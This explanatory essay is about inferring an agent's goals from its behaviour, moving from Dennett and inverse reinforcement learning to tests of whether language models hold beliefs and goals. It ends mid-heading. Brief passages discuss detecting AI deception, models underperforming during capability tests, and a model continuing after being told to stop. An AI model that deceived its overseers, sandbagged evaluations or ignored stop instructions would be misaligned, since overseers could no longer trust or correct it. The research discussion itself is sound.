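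We have no usable wiring diagram for people. But if you throw a brick at someone, you don't need to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles to predict that he will duck. Such predictions are quick but often rough. Dennett remarks that a person using the intentional stance in chess can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three possible moves in a position with thirty.

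### Patterns with noise

A method may pick out something real even if it often fails. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates this with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that each picture shows five black bars. Dennett had his computer add random errors. The bars are still easy to see in most of the pictures, but in one the errors hide them completely.

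Dennett says a pattern is really there if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the dots. "Ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and the following" qualifies as long as there aren't too many exceptions. The same test works for the foreman's record. Once he sets aside the four explained failures, he could record the remaining 96 lightings as 96 ones and zeros, or he could write "she stops the belt, except at these two lightings" and give their positions. The positions take only 14 binary digits, in addition to the rule itself. If she had stopped the belt at random half of the time, listing the exceptions would save him nothing.

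Observers can reasonably differ about how detailed the rule should be. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors when choosing his odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but each of his predictions takes more work. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, since he can make more bets in the same time.

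The case becomes harder when both men interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but sometimes make different predictions. These may be about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. Each man treats his own wrong predictions as noise. Suppose each is right in some of the disputed cases, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve his account. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which account describes Ella's real beliefs.

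Davidson accepted that different interpretations of a person can be equally correct, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, because his two imagined interpreters, Jones and Brown, make different predictions about what the same person will do.

Some interpretations are still wrong. If Ella picks up a loaded gun and an interpreter insists that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then needs another story to explain that mistake, his account is wrong. Dennett also points out that no one has got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers find.

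There may be more to find than Dennett allows. Someone who bets only when Jones and Brown agree will probably be right more often than either of them, which suggests that each missed something the other noticed. But this third person makes no predictions about the disputed cases, which are the ones that distinguish the two accounts.

Suppose a foreman says that a worker stops the belt because a lamp lights, with occasional lapses. Another observer may say that she stops it to please the supervisor and hardly cares about the lamp. Both will expect her to stop the belt most times the lamp lights. To find out whether her record supports one explanation over the other, they need to say exactly how often, and when, each expects her to fail to stop it.

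### The noisy-choice model

Statisticians and computer scientists who infer goals from behaviour often assume that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes choose something worse. In the *noisy-choice model*, the probability that someone will take an action is proportional to

exp(β × the value of the action to her),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To get the probability itself, you work out this quantity for every action open to her and divide the one you want by the sum. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also call people who choose in this way "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann-rational".

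The number β (beta) measures how closely her choices follow her values. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she takes the best action more reliably. Suppose stopping the belt is worth 1 to the worker and letting it run is worth 0. She stops it 50 per cent of the time if β is 0, 73 per cent if β is 1, 88 per cent if β is 2, and 98 per cent if β is about 3.9.

The model also implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If a colleague's fingers are near the rollers, and stopping the belt is therefore worth 2 instead of 1, a worker with a β of 3.9 will let it run about once in 2,400 lightings instead of once in 50. This drop is plausible if the mistakes are lapses of effort, but less so if the worker hasn't seen the lamp.

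A more basic difficulty is that β and the values always appear multiplied together. A worker who cares twice as much about stopping the belt but has half the β will behave exactly the same way. So even within the model, the foreman can infer only the product of the two from her success rate, not how much she cares or how reliable she is. To separate them, he would need to fix one of them independently, for example by assuming that β is about the same for everyone in the factory.

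The model can also mislead an observer when mistakes are systematic. Suppose the man who wants to lose weight values salad enough that, according to the model, he will choose cake only 12 per cent of the time. If he orders cake ten days in a row, the model gives that run a probability of less than one in a billion, so an observer who relies on it will conclude that he prefers cake, even though he may simply give in every time he is offered it. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans and colleagues have tried to deal with such cases by building particular weaknesses into the model, such as planning only a short way ahead or discounting the future inconsistently, and then inferring a person's weaknesses and preferences together.

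### Where the failures fall

The foreman can compare the explanations more simply if he states in advance how often he would expect a failure under each. Suppose he was absent and took his record from a counter on the belt. A supervisor stood beside the worker for 88 of the 96 clear lightings, and the worker was alone for the other 8. She let the belt run twice.

The *lamp hypothesis* is that the worker takes the lamp as a reason to stop the belt but fails to stop it 2 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone is there. The *supervisor hypothesis* is that she wants to please the supervisor, so she stops the belt 99 per cent of the time when he is watching and 50 per cent when he isn't.

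For each hypothesis, the foreman multiplies together the probabilities of everything she did. Then he divides one result by the other to see which hypothesis made her record more likely, and by how much. (This treats each lighting as independent of the rest.)

Suppose she was alone both times she let the belt run. A failure when she is alone has a probability of 0.5 on the supervisor hypothesis and 0.02 on the lamp hypothesis, so each failure favours the supervisor hypothesis by 25 to 1, and the two together favour it by 625 to 1. But she also stopped the belt 6 times when she was alone. Each of those stops favours the lamp hypothesis by 0.98 to 0.5, or 1.96 to 1, and the six together favour it by about 57 to 1. Each of her 88 stops in front of the supervisor favours the supervisor hypothesis very slightly, and together they favour it by about 2.4 to 1. Overall, the record favours the supervisor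 hypothesis by about 27 to 1 (625 ÷ 57 × 2.4, using unrounded figures).

| When she let the belt run | Which hypothesis the record favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Both times when alone | Supervisor | 27 to 1 |
| Once alone, once in front of the supervisor | Lamp | 3.7 to 1 |
| Both times in front of the supervisor | Lamp | 364 to 1 |

Her stops account for most of the 364. If both failures happened in front of the supervisor, she stopped the belt all 8 times she was alone, which would be surprising if she stopped it only half the time without him. The two failures contribute a factor of only 4.

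If the foreman knew only that there had been two failures, and not when they happened, the record would favour the lamp hypothesis by nearly 5 to 1. So the timing of the failures matters more than their number. A foreman who kept a running total of unexplained failures would miss this if he counted them all equally.

To get the odds that a hypothesis is true, he has to multiply the odds in the table by the odds he gave it beforehand. If he had known the worker for years and thought the lamp hypothesis ten times as likely, a record that favours the supervisor hypothesis by 27 to 1 should leave him thinking it 2.7 times as likely as the other. The result also depends on the percentages he chose. If he had supposed that, under the supervisor hypothesis, she stops the belt 75 per cent of the time when alone in case the supervisor comes back, two failures when alone would favour that hypothesis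 by about 77 to 1. He should therefore choose the percentages before he looks at when the failures happened.

The comparison has a more serious limitation. In the 40 lightings after the first 100, the worker stopped the belt 20 times out of 20 in front of the supervisor and 12 times out of 20 alone. That record favours the supervisor hypothesis over the lamp hypothesis by about 58 million to 1, but only because the lamp hypothesis assumes that she lapses equally rarely everywhere. She may take the lamp as a reason to stop the belt and drift off when she is alone. If this *attention hypothesis* also gives her a 99 per cent chance of stopping the belt in front of the supervisor and a 50 per cent chance alone, it gives every possible record the same probability as the supervisor hypothesis does, so the odds between them will stay at 1 to 1 however long the foreman watches.

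In the noisy-choice model, the supervisor hypothesis implies that stopping the belt is worth nothing to her when she is alone. On the attention hypothesis, it is worth as much as ever, but her β falls to 0. The foreman and someone who held the other hypothesis would expect the same behaviour from her but disagree about which parts of it were mistakes. Dennett mentions a similar case in a footnote, where two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of who is right has no answer.

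### Absurd explanations that fit

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the foreman's difficulty is completely general. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries to work out what people want from what they do, so that machines can act on it. In their terms, an agent's *reward function* represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her *planner* is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases and weaknesses. Her *policy* is what she does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward function from it.

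Suppose, for simplicity, that when the lamp lights, the worker always stops the belt if the supervisor is there and never stops it if she is alone. The first row of the table gives a sensible explanation. The other three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs of planner and reward.

| What she wants | How her wants lead to actions |
|---|---|
| To stop the belt whenever the lamp is lit | She does what she wants, except that she drifts off when alone |
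| Nothing (every action has a reward of 0) | She would do these same things whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does (a reward of 1 for each thing she does and 0 for anything else) | She always takes the action with the highest reward |
| To avoid exactly what she does (a reward of −1 for each thing she does and 0 for anything else) | She always takes the action with the lowest reward |

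All four give the right behaviour. For example, she lets the belt run when the lamp lights and she is alone. If she wants to do exactly what she does, letting it run has a reward of 1 and stopping it has a reward of 0, so someone who takes the highest reward lets it run. If she wants to avoid exactly what she does, the rewards are −1 and 0, so someone who takes the lowest reward also lets it run. If she wants nothing, her planner still produces the same behaviour, because it doesn't depend on her wants.

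For any agent, an observer can pick any reward function, such as a passion for waltzes, and combine it with a planner that leads from that passion to what the agent actually does. He can also take the sensible explanation and reverse both its reward function and its planner. The worker then wants the belt to run whenever the lamp is lit, but pursues this goal so perversely that she stops the belt whenever somebody is watching.

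Further observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They compare the result to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what *is* the case implies what *ought* to be. The observer can't conclude from behaviour alone what the agent is trying to achieve.

Although these explanations all predict the same behaviour, the difference between them matters to someone who wants to help the person. Suppose she buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The advertisement may have given her a new desire, which she acted on rationally, or it may have overridden her judgement and got her to buy something she doesn't want. Both explanations predict the sale, but a friend who accepted the first would buy her another one for her birthday. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on a result by Tom Everitt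 and colleagues about how badly such help can go. If the helper has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever he does, there is some reward function under which he falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest shortfall possible under any reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The natural response is to dismiss three of the four explanations as ridiculous and prefer the simplest one. Scientists also have endlessly many theories that fit their data, and they can usually choose between them by preferring simpler ones.

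Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of it. Their argument that simplicity doesn't help goes roughly as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits the worker's behaviour contains a complete description of that behaviour, because you can apply the planner to the reward function and read off what she does.
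2. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than a description of her behaviour on its own.
3. Given a description of her behaviour, it takes only a few more lines of program to produce any of the degenerate pairs. For instance, you write "give a reward of 1 to whatever the description says she does" and "take the highest reward".
4. So the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations that fit.

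A compact theory of the worker's behaviour doesn't avoid this problem, because a degenerate explanation can be built from it. Suppose the shortest description of everything she does is "she wants to stop the belt but drifts off when alone". It is only slightly longer to say that she wants to do exactly what someone would do who wanted to stop the belt but drifted off when alone.

The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since they differ by only two minus signs. An observer therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether the worker wants to protect people's hands or crush them.

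Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. To say how irrational a person is, an observer has to specify the size of every bias she has, which takes a lot of information. For instance, the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this claim about complexity but present it only as a conjecture. The rest of the result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest program.

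"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" discusses some ways to repair the preference for simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, in which nearly all the complexity is on one side, but an observer can still meet the requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

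The result creates a problem for anyone using Dennett's test to find out what people's goals are. A short description of the worker's behaviour shows that there is a pattern in it, but several incompatible accounts of what she wants provide equally short descriptions. Dennett might not mind, since he already thinks that nothing deeper need settle such questions. He could add that "she wants nothing, and does all this anyway" is useless for prediction, because one must already know what she does to fill in the details. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help the foreman choose between the supervisor hypothesis and the attention hypothesis, since he can use either to make predictions.

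### Assumptions about rationality

People constantly attribute goals to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they have not learned from observation, which the pair call *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals an agent is likely to have and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. It excludes the worker who would do the same things whatever she wanted and the worker who always takes the worst action, since neither is largely rational. But it doesn't exclude the worker who wants to do exactly what she does. She is perfectly rational, so if charity meant only finding as much rationality as possible, attributing those wants to her would be the best explanation. The foreman therefore also has to assume something about wants, for instance that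 they are fairly stable and have a point that others can see. People don't normally want to stop a belt at 10.14 and let it run at 10.52 for no further reason. Glock's appeal to shared needs and emotions may be more useful here than it was as an objection to Davidson, because it suggests where an observer can get his expectations about what others want.

The assumptions must be strong enough to exclude absurd explanations but weak enough to allow for real biases. Armstrong and Mindermann think that noisy rationality is too strong, that simplicity is too weak, and that many possible assumptions lie between them. They see promise in a method where the computer first assumes that a person is noisily rational, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit her systematic mistakes. They also warn that a computer with the wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

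People may not share enough assumptions for this to work. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle concerning risky choices. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions in a survey can affect what people say about their own values. So we can't always determine the worker's goals by asking her what she wants and which of her actions were mistakes.

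That evidence shows only that people disagree about difficult cases. The shared assumptions are probably good enough for most attributions, such as judging whether a worker who nearly always stops the belt wants to crush her colleagues' hands. The foreman will have more trouble judging whether a worker who stops the belt only in front of the supervisor lacks concern or concentration, because sensible people could easily disagree about that.

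### Changing the circumstances

Another reply, that the foreman should watch the worker in more varied circumstances, works only if she is perfectly rational. If she always does what is best for her, an observer who sees her in enough different environments can work out what she wants, except for differences of scale that don't matter. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out for agents who make mistakes, because the absurd explanations cover every environment anyone could put her in.

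But the foreman can learn a great deal from new circumstances once he has made some assumptions. He could fit a buzzer that sounds when the lamp lights. If the worker's attention drifts when she is alone, the buzzer should bring it back, and she should stop the belt nearly every time. If she stops the belt only to please the supervisor, the buzzer should make little difference. He can then compare these two hypotheses, which he couldn't separate by counting stops without the buzzer. He has to assume that a buzzer affects what people notice and not what they want. Nothing in her behaviour can prove this, but it is hard to believe that she would start caring about safety when the buzzer sounds and stop caring when it goes quiet.

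Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend such tests and give this example: a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is to see how the dog behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it whines in the same way, this suggests it is not responding to what the owner believes.

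Smith and colleagues propose to test language models similarly, by changing what a model has reason to believe and seeing how its behaviour changes. They think that attributing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult at best, and that at worst there may be no fact that settles which attribution is right. Eight years after Armstrong and Mindermann's result, researchers on this problem still treat an agent's behaviour in varied circumstances as evidence about its goals, but don't expect it to be enough to identify them in every case.

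### Looking inside the agent

Two agents who behave identically may work differently inside, and the difference may show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, which would end the hand and let Bob win. Instead she calls, so they compare cards and the better hand wins.

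She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. In that case, she has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand, and she is calling so that he can win a lot of her money. The two goals are opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

Suppose we could read the program that Alice runs. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. If she runs the first, she is after the money, and if she runs the second, she is after Bob. (We could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who draws conclusions from this is already making many normative assumptions.)

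The evidence depends on how well we understand the program. We have to be confident that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" stands for Alice's chance of winning. If it stood for Bob's, the first program would be a plan for Alice to lose. Brains don't even have labels, so researchers who look for goals there face the problem von Wright raised about finding the neural pattern for thirst.

Looking inside an agent can help to identify its goals. Suppose a scan shows activity in one part of the worker's brain just before she stops the belt. To find out what the activity is related to, researchers could light the lamp while the supervisor is away, and send the supervisor in while the lamp is dark. If the activity occurs when the supervisor is there and hardly ever when only the lamp is lit, the foreman has evidence for the supervisor hypothesis that he couldn't have got from the counter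 on the belt. But the activity might also be a sign that she has become more alert because someone has come in, as he would expect if the attention hypothesis were true. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to know what wanting to please someone looks like in her brain, and they could learn that only from occasions when they already knew what she wanted.

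## Whether an AI system's behaviour reflects the goals ascribed to it

Suppose the factory puts a large language model in charge of one of its belts. This is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text, and that companies then train further to follow instructions. When the lamp lights, a sensor sends the model a message, and the model can reply with a command that stops the belt. Its instructions are to stop the belt whenever the lamp is lit. It does so 94 times out of 100, and the foreman can explain four of the six failures.

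He can test the model more easily than he could test the worker. He can send it exactly the same message 30 times and compare the replies, or change one word and send it again, without tiring or offending anyone. But he knows much less about what the model might want, if it wants anything.

### Drives, words and roles

An observer who knows what an animal wants can often work out what it believes. If a hungry dog starts digging under a tree, it probably believes there is food there. Smith and colleagues note that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's motives in most situations. Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer predict the third. With a language model, researchers don't know which drives to attribute, or whether to attribute any, so they have to work out both beliefs and desires from the actions alone. One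 might suggest that a model wants to reduce its training error. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal wants to spread its genes, which isn't something animals think about.

It can even be hard to say what counts as an action. If the worker insists that the rollers have no power but keeps her hands well away from them, what she does is better evidence of her beliefs than what she says. A model that only holds conversations may assert something in one and deny it in the next, and it does nothing else that would show which statement reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that also do things, such as writing and running software. The model at the belt is a better subject than a chatbot for the same reason.

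A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with its prompt. Smith and colleagues used a prompt from an honesty test that cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini replied that all the documents were secure, but it also described the agent's posture and expression, as in a novel. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing after prompts from this test, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They think the first prompt produced fiction and the second changed what the model believed about itself. If so, neither false statement is a clear case of lying.

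Role-play also complicates the attribution of goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model, each with a file that records its observations and plans in plain sentences. One inhabitant, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without this goal little would connect its many conversations. That seems right, and it is a good reason to attribute the goal to the inhabitant. But the underlying model may be writing the part of someone who wants a party. Inside the town, an observer should predict the same behaviour either way, but the predictions would differ if somebody told the model that the role-play was over.

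### What the agent could have done

An observer can also pick a possible goal and measure how well an agent's behaviour serves it, without first deciding what drives the agent has. Cano Córdoba (2025) develops such a measure in *Towards Responsible AI*, having first published it with colleagues in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). He has in mind accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, where investigators want to know whether the car was trying to.

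They need three probabilities. P_max is how likely the collision would be if the car did everything it could to bring it about, and P_min is how likely it would be if the car did everything it could to prevent it. P is how likely the collision is given how the car actually drives. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the car's choices matter in a given situation. The quotient measures how far the car uses that influence to promote the collision. It ranges from 0, when the car does its best to prevent the collision, to 1, when the car does its best to cause it.

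Suppose the car could make the probability of a collision anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, and its driving makes it 70 per cent. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and its quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. A second later the car is on ice. Whatever it does, the probability will be between 25 and 35 per cent, and its driving makes it 34 per cent. The quotient is now 0.9, but this means little because the agency is only 0.1. Cano Córdoba therefore weights each quotient by the agency at that moment. The weighted average is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.77.

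In his experiments, he counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the average agency is at least 0.5. The average agency in this example is 0.45, so the quotient does not yet count as evidence either way.

When agency is too low, investigators can vary the circumstances. Cano Córdoba simulated a street with a crosswalk, a puddle that made the road slippery and a parked truck that hid the pedestrian. He programmed one car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it could. In the original accident, this car's quotient was 0.73 but its agency was only 0.18. He then generated similar accidents, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. He also tested a cautious car and a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian.

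| Car | Accidents examined | Quotient | Agency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | It intended the collision |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough either way |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | It did not intend the collision |

The results fit how he designed the cars. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, and he describes the thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary.

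The measure doesn't require perfection, because an agent may intend an outcome and still pursue it badly. Cano Córdoba gives three reasons this can happen. The agent's training may have ended before it learned the best way to reach the goal, it may be trading off several goals, or it may have learned in an environment that differs from its current one. The model at the belt, for instance, might not have had enough practice with the sensor's messages, might be weighing the instruction about the lamp against another to finish orders on time, or might have trained with a sensor that worded its messages differently. A quotient of 0.8 would fit any of these explanations. The foreman would still have to find out which applied, because more training might fix the first problem but wouldn't resolve a conflict between instructions.

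Smith and colleagues describe an apparent conflict between goals in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. They gave it a multiple-choice question along with a claim that the right answer would help the user make a weapon. The prompt asked for only a single letter. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter and then immediately told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. If it had been trying to deceive the user, it probably would not have announced this. It seems more likely that its training to refuse dangerous requests conflicted with the instruction to give a letter.

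The measure works less well when the system has a wrong model of its environment. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera misreads 30 as 80 on speed-limit signs. In slow zones it accelerates to 80 km/h, which counts as evidence that it intends to speed, although it is trying to drive at the limit. He replies that the car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose, because it speeds systematically rather than by accident. That view is reasonable for deciding who should pay for the damage. But the two cars would behave differently if the city broadcast its speed limits by radio, and an engineer who mistook one for the other would try to fix the wrong part.

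### Whether such a measure is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing that goal. On this definition, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze counts as directed at cheese, unlike one that wanders at random.

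But if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any cheese-seeking mouse could. The same is true if a black hole has replaced the cheese and will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues hold that nothing is directed at an outcome it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects the outcome may depend on how we describe its choices.

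Cano Córdoba's measure handles these cases fairly well. If nothing the mouse does changes the probability of the outcome, P_max equals P_min and the agency is 0. The quotient is then 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so an observer using it reaches no conclusion rather than a wrong one.

Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and in an ordinary maze it would take the same path in each case. An experimenter can replace the cheese with cream cheese to rule out some of these, but someone can always draw a finer distinction. Cano Córdoba's investigators also have to name a goal before they can calculate anything, and a car could have the same quotient for hitting a pedestrian and for hitting this particular pedestrian.

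The investigators must also decide what to compare the agent with. Cano Córdoba leaves out cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moves is not a fair standard of safe driving. Choices like this can change the result considerably. Suppose a car's driving makes a collision 50 per cent likely, and the most dangerous driving would make it 60 per cent likely. The quotient is 0.83 if we allow cars that never move, since P_min is then 0, but 0.5 if the safest car we allow has a 40 per cent chance of a collision.

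Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an agent would help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts). These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network. The result is weak evidence for this, since networks can perform the same task with very different weights, and a program that used the networks' activity as they ran might have done better.

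Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on choices the observer makes, but this doesn't make it a matter of opinion. The distance to a town depends on where you start, but you can still get it wrong. Similarly, once investigators have chosen an outcome and a standard of comparison, a car's quotient is a fact about the car. They can't calculate whether the car is pursuing that outcome, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone could never settle this. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures in suitable settings.

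List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, raises a similar worry about Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system counts as an agent if treating it as one yields useful predictions. He thinks many people will find that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, as economists and historians do when they explain people's actions by citing their goals. This standard is somewhat stricter, because an observer may predict a system well and still explain it poorly.

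### Unable or not trying

P_max is what the best possible agent could achieve, so an agent that isn't very capable will get a low quotient even if it tries as hard as it can. In *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate ability from effort. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, the researchers first estimate a model's abilities in controlled conditions, then calculate the best it could do with those abilities and compare this with what it actually does.

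Suppose the model at the belt also has to order spare parts from the cheapest supplier. Separate tests show how well it reads price lists and compares prices, and the foreman works out that it would find the cheapest supplier 80 times out of 100 if it fully used these abilities. It actually does so 50 times. Of the 50 misses, 20 are due to a lack of ability and 30 to something else, such as stopping halfway down the list.

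The foreman shouldn't immediately conclude that the model lacks the goal of saving money, because carrying out many steps in a row may require an ability that tests of the separate steps don't measure. If the model also underperformed during the tests, he will have underestimated its abilities, and it will look more goal-directed than it is. Similarly, if a model continues after being told to stop, an investigator should rule out a misunderstanding before attributing to it a goal of continuing.

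### Systematic and scattered errors

A model that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error fits this description. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version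 of the formula that works with probabilities.)

The researchers generally gave a model each question at least 30 times. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions didn't fully explain this, because among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, though about equally accurate.

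Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, more scattered, but that trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that very capable AI systems may fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they tested models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

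Error-incoherence is also only indirect evidence about goals. A model that misreads the same sensor message every time makes systematic errors without having a wrong goal. The share of error that comes from variance also depends on which situations an observer treats as the same. For example, the worker stopped the belt at 32 of the last 40 lightings. If the foreman scores each stop as 1 and each failure as 0, and the target is 1, variance accounts for 80 per cent of her error. If he calculates the share separately for the 20 lightings with the supervisor and the 20 without, variance accounts for only 60 per cent. If all 8 failures came just after the supervisor had left, and none of her solitary stops did, he could separate those occasions too, and the share would fall to 0.

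Her behaviour is the same throughout, and the foreman has only sorted it more finely. Wittgenstein's remark that there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes therefore applies here too. Hägele and colleagues avoid part of the problem by repeating the same question, but a goal that showed only in certain circumstances could still look like random mistakes to someone who didn't know which circumstances to separate.

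### Predicting choices from beliefs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict its choices. They stated what was at stake in many of their prompts, so they already knew what the model was supposed to aim for and could concentrate on what it believed.

In one of Smolin and Wilder's tasks, a model had to decide whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. The instructions might be to test anyone whose probability of having the disease was above 20 per cent. A model that estimates the probability at 25 per cent should then recommend the test, but not if the threshold were 33 per cent. Smolin and Wilder also expressed the same thresholds as the relative harm of the two possible errors and as bets. A threshold of 20 per cent is equivalent to treating a missed case as four times as bad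 as a needless test, or to taking a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas, two of which were Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who is secretly the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they collected 16 responses from each of nine models: a probability, two other ratings of how likely something was, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then used some of the responses to infer a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other responses.

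This worked well for the most capable models, which included versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Given two cases in which a model responded differently, the predictions ordered them correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Predictions for the best models remained accurate even when the researchers had fitted their method without any examples of that kind of instruction or that area. The weaker models were much less predictable. They also often needed a higher probability before saying yes when the decision was a bet, although the stakes were equivalent.

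So attributing beliefs to the best current models is more than a figure of speech, at least for one-off decisions like these. The result tells us less about goals, because the prompts with thresholds, costs and bets supplied the goal. The experiment shows that strong models come fairly close to following such instructions, but it doesn't show what goals, if any, a model has when nobody gives it one. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

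A further experiment by Smolin and Wilder may help explain the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore reach different conclusions on different runs and still act sensibly on each one. If so, its errors would look random across runs, even though each run made sense on its own.

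### What a model writes about its reasons

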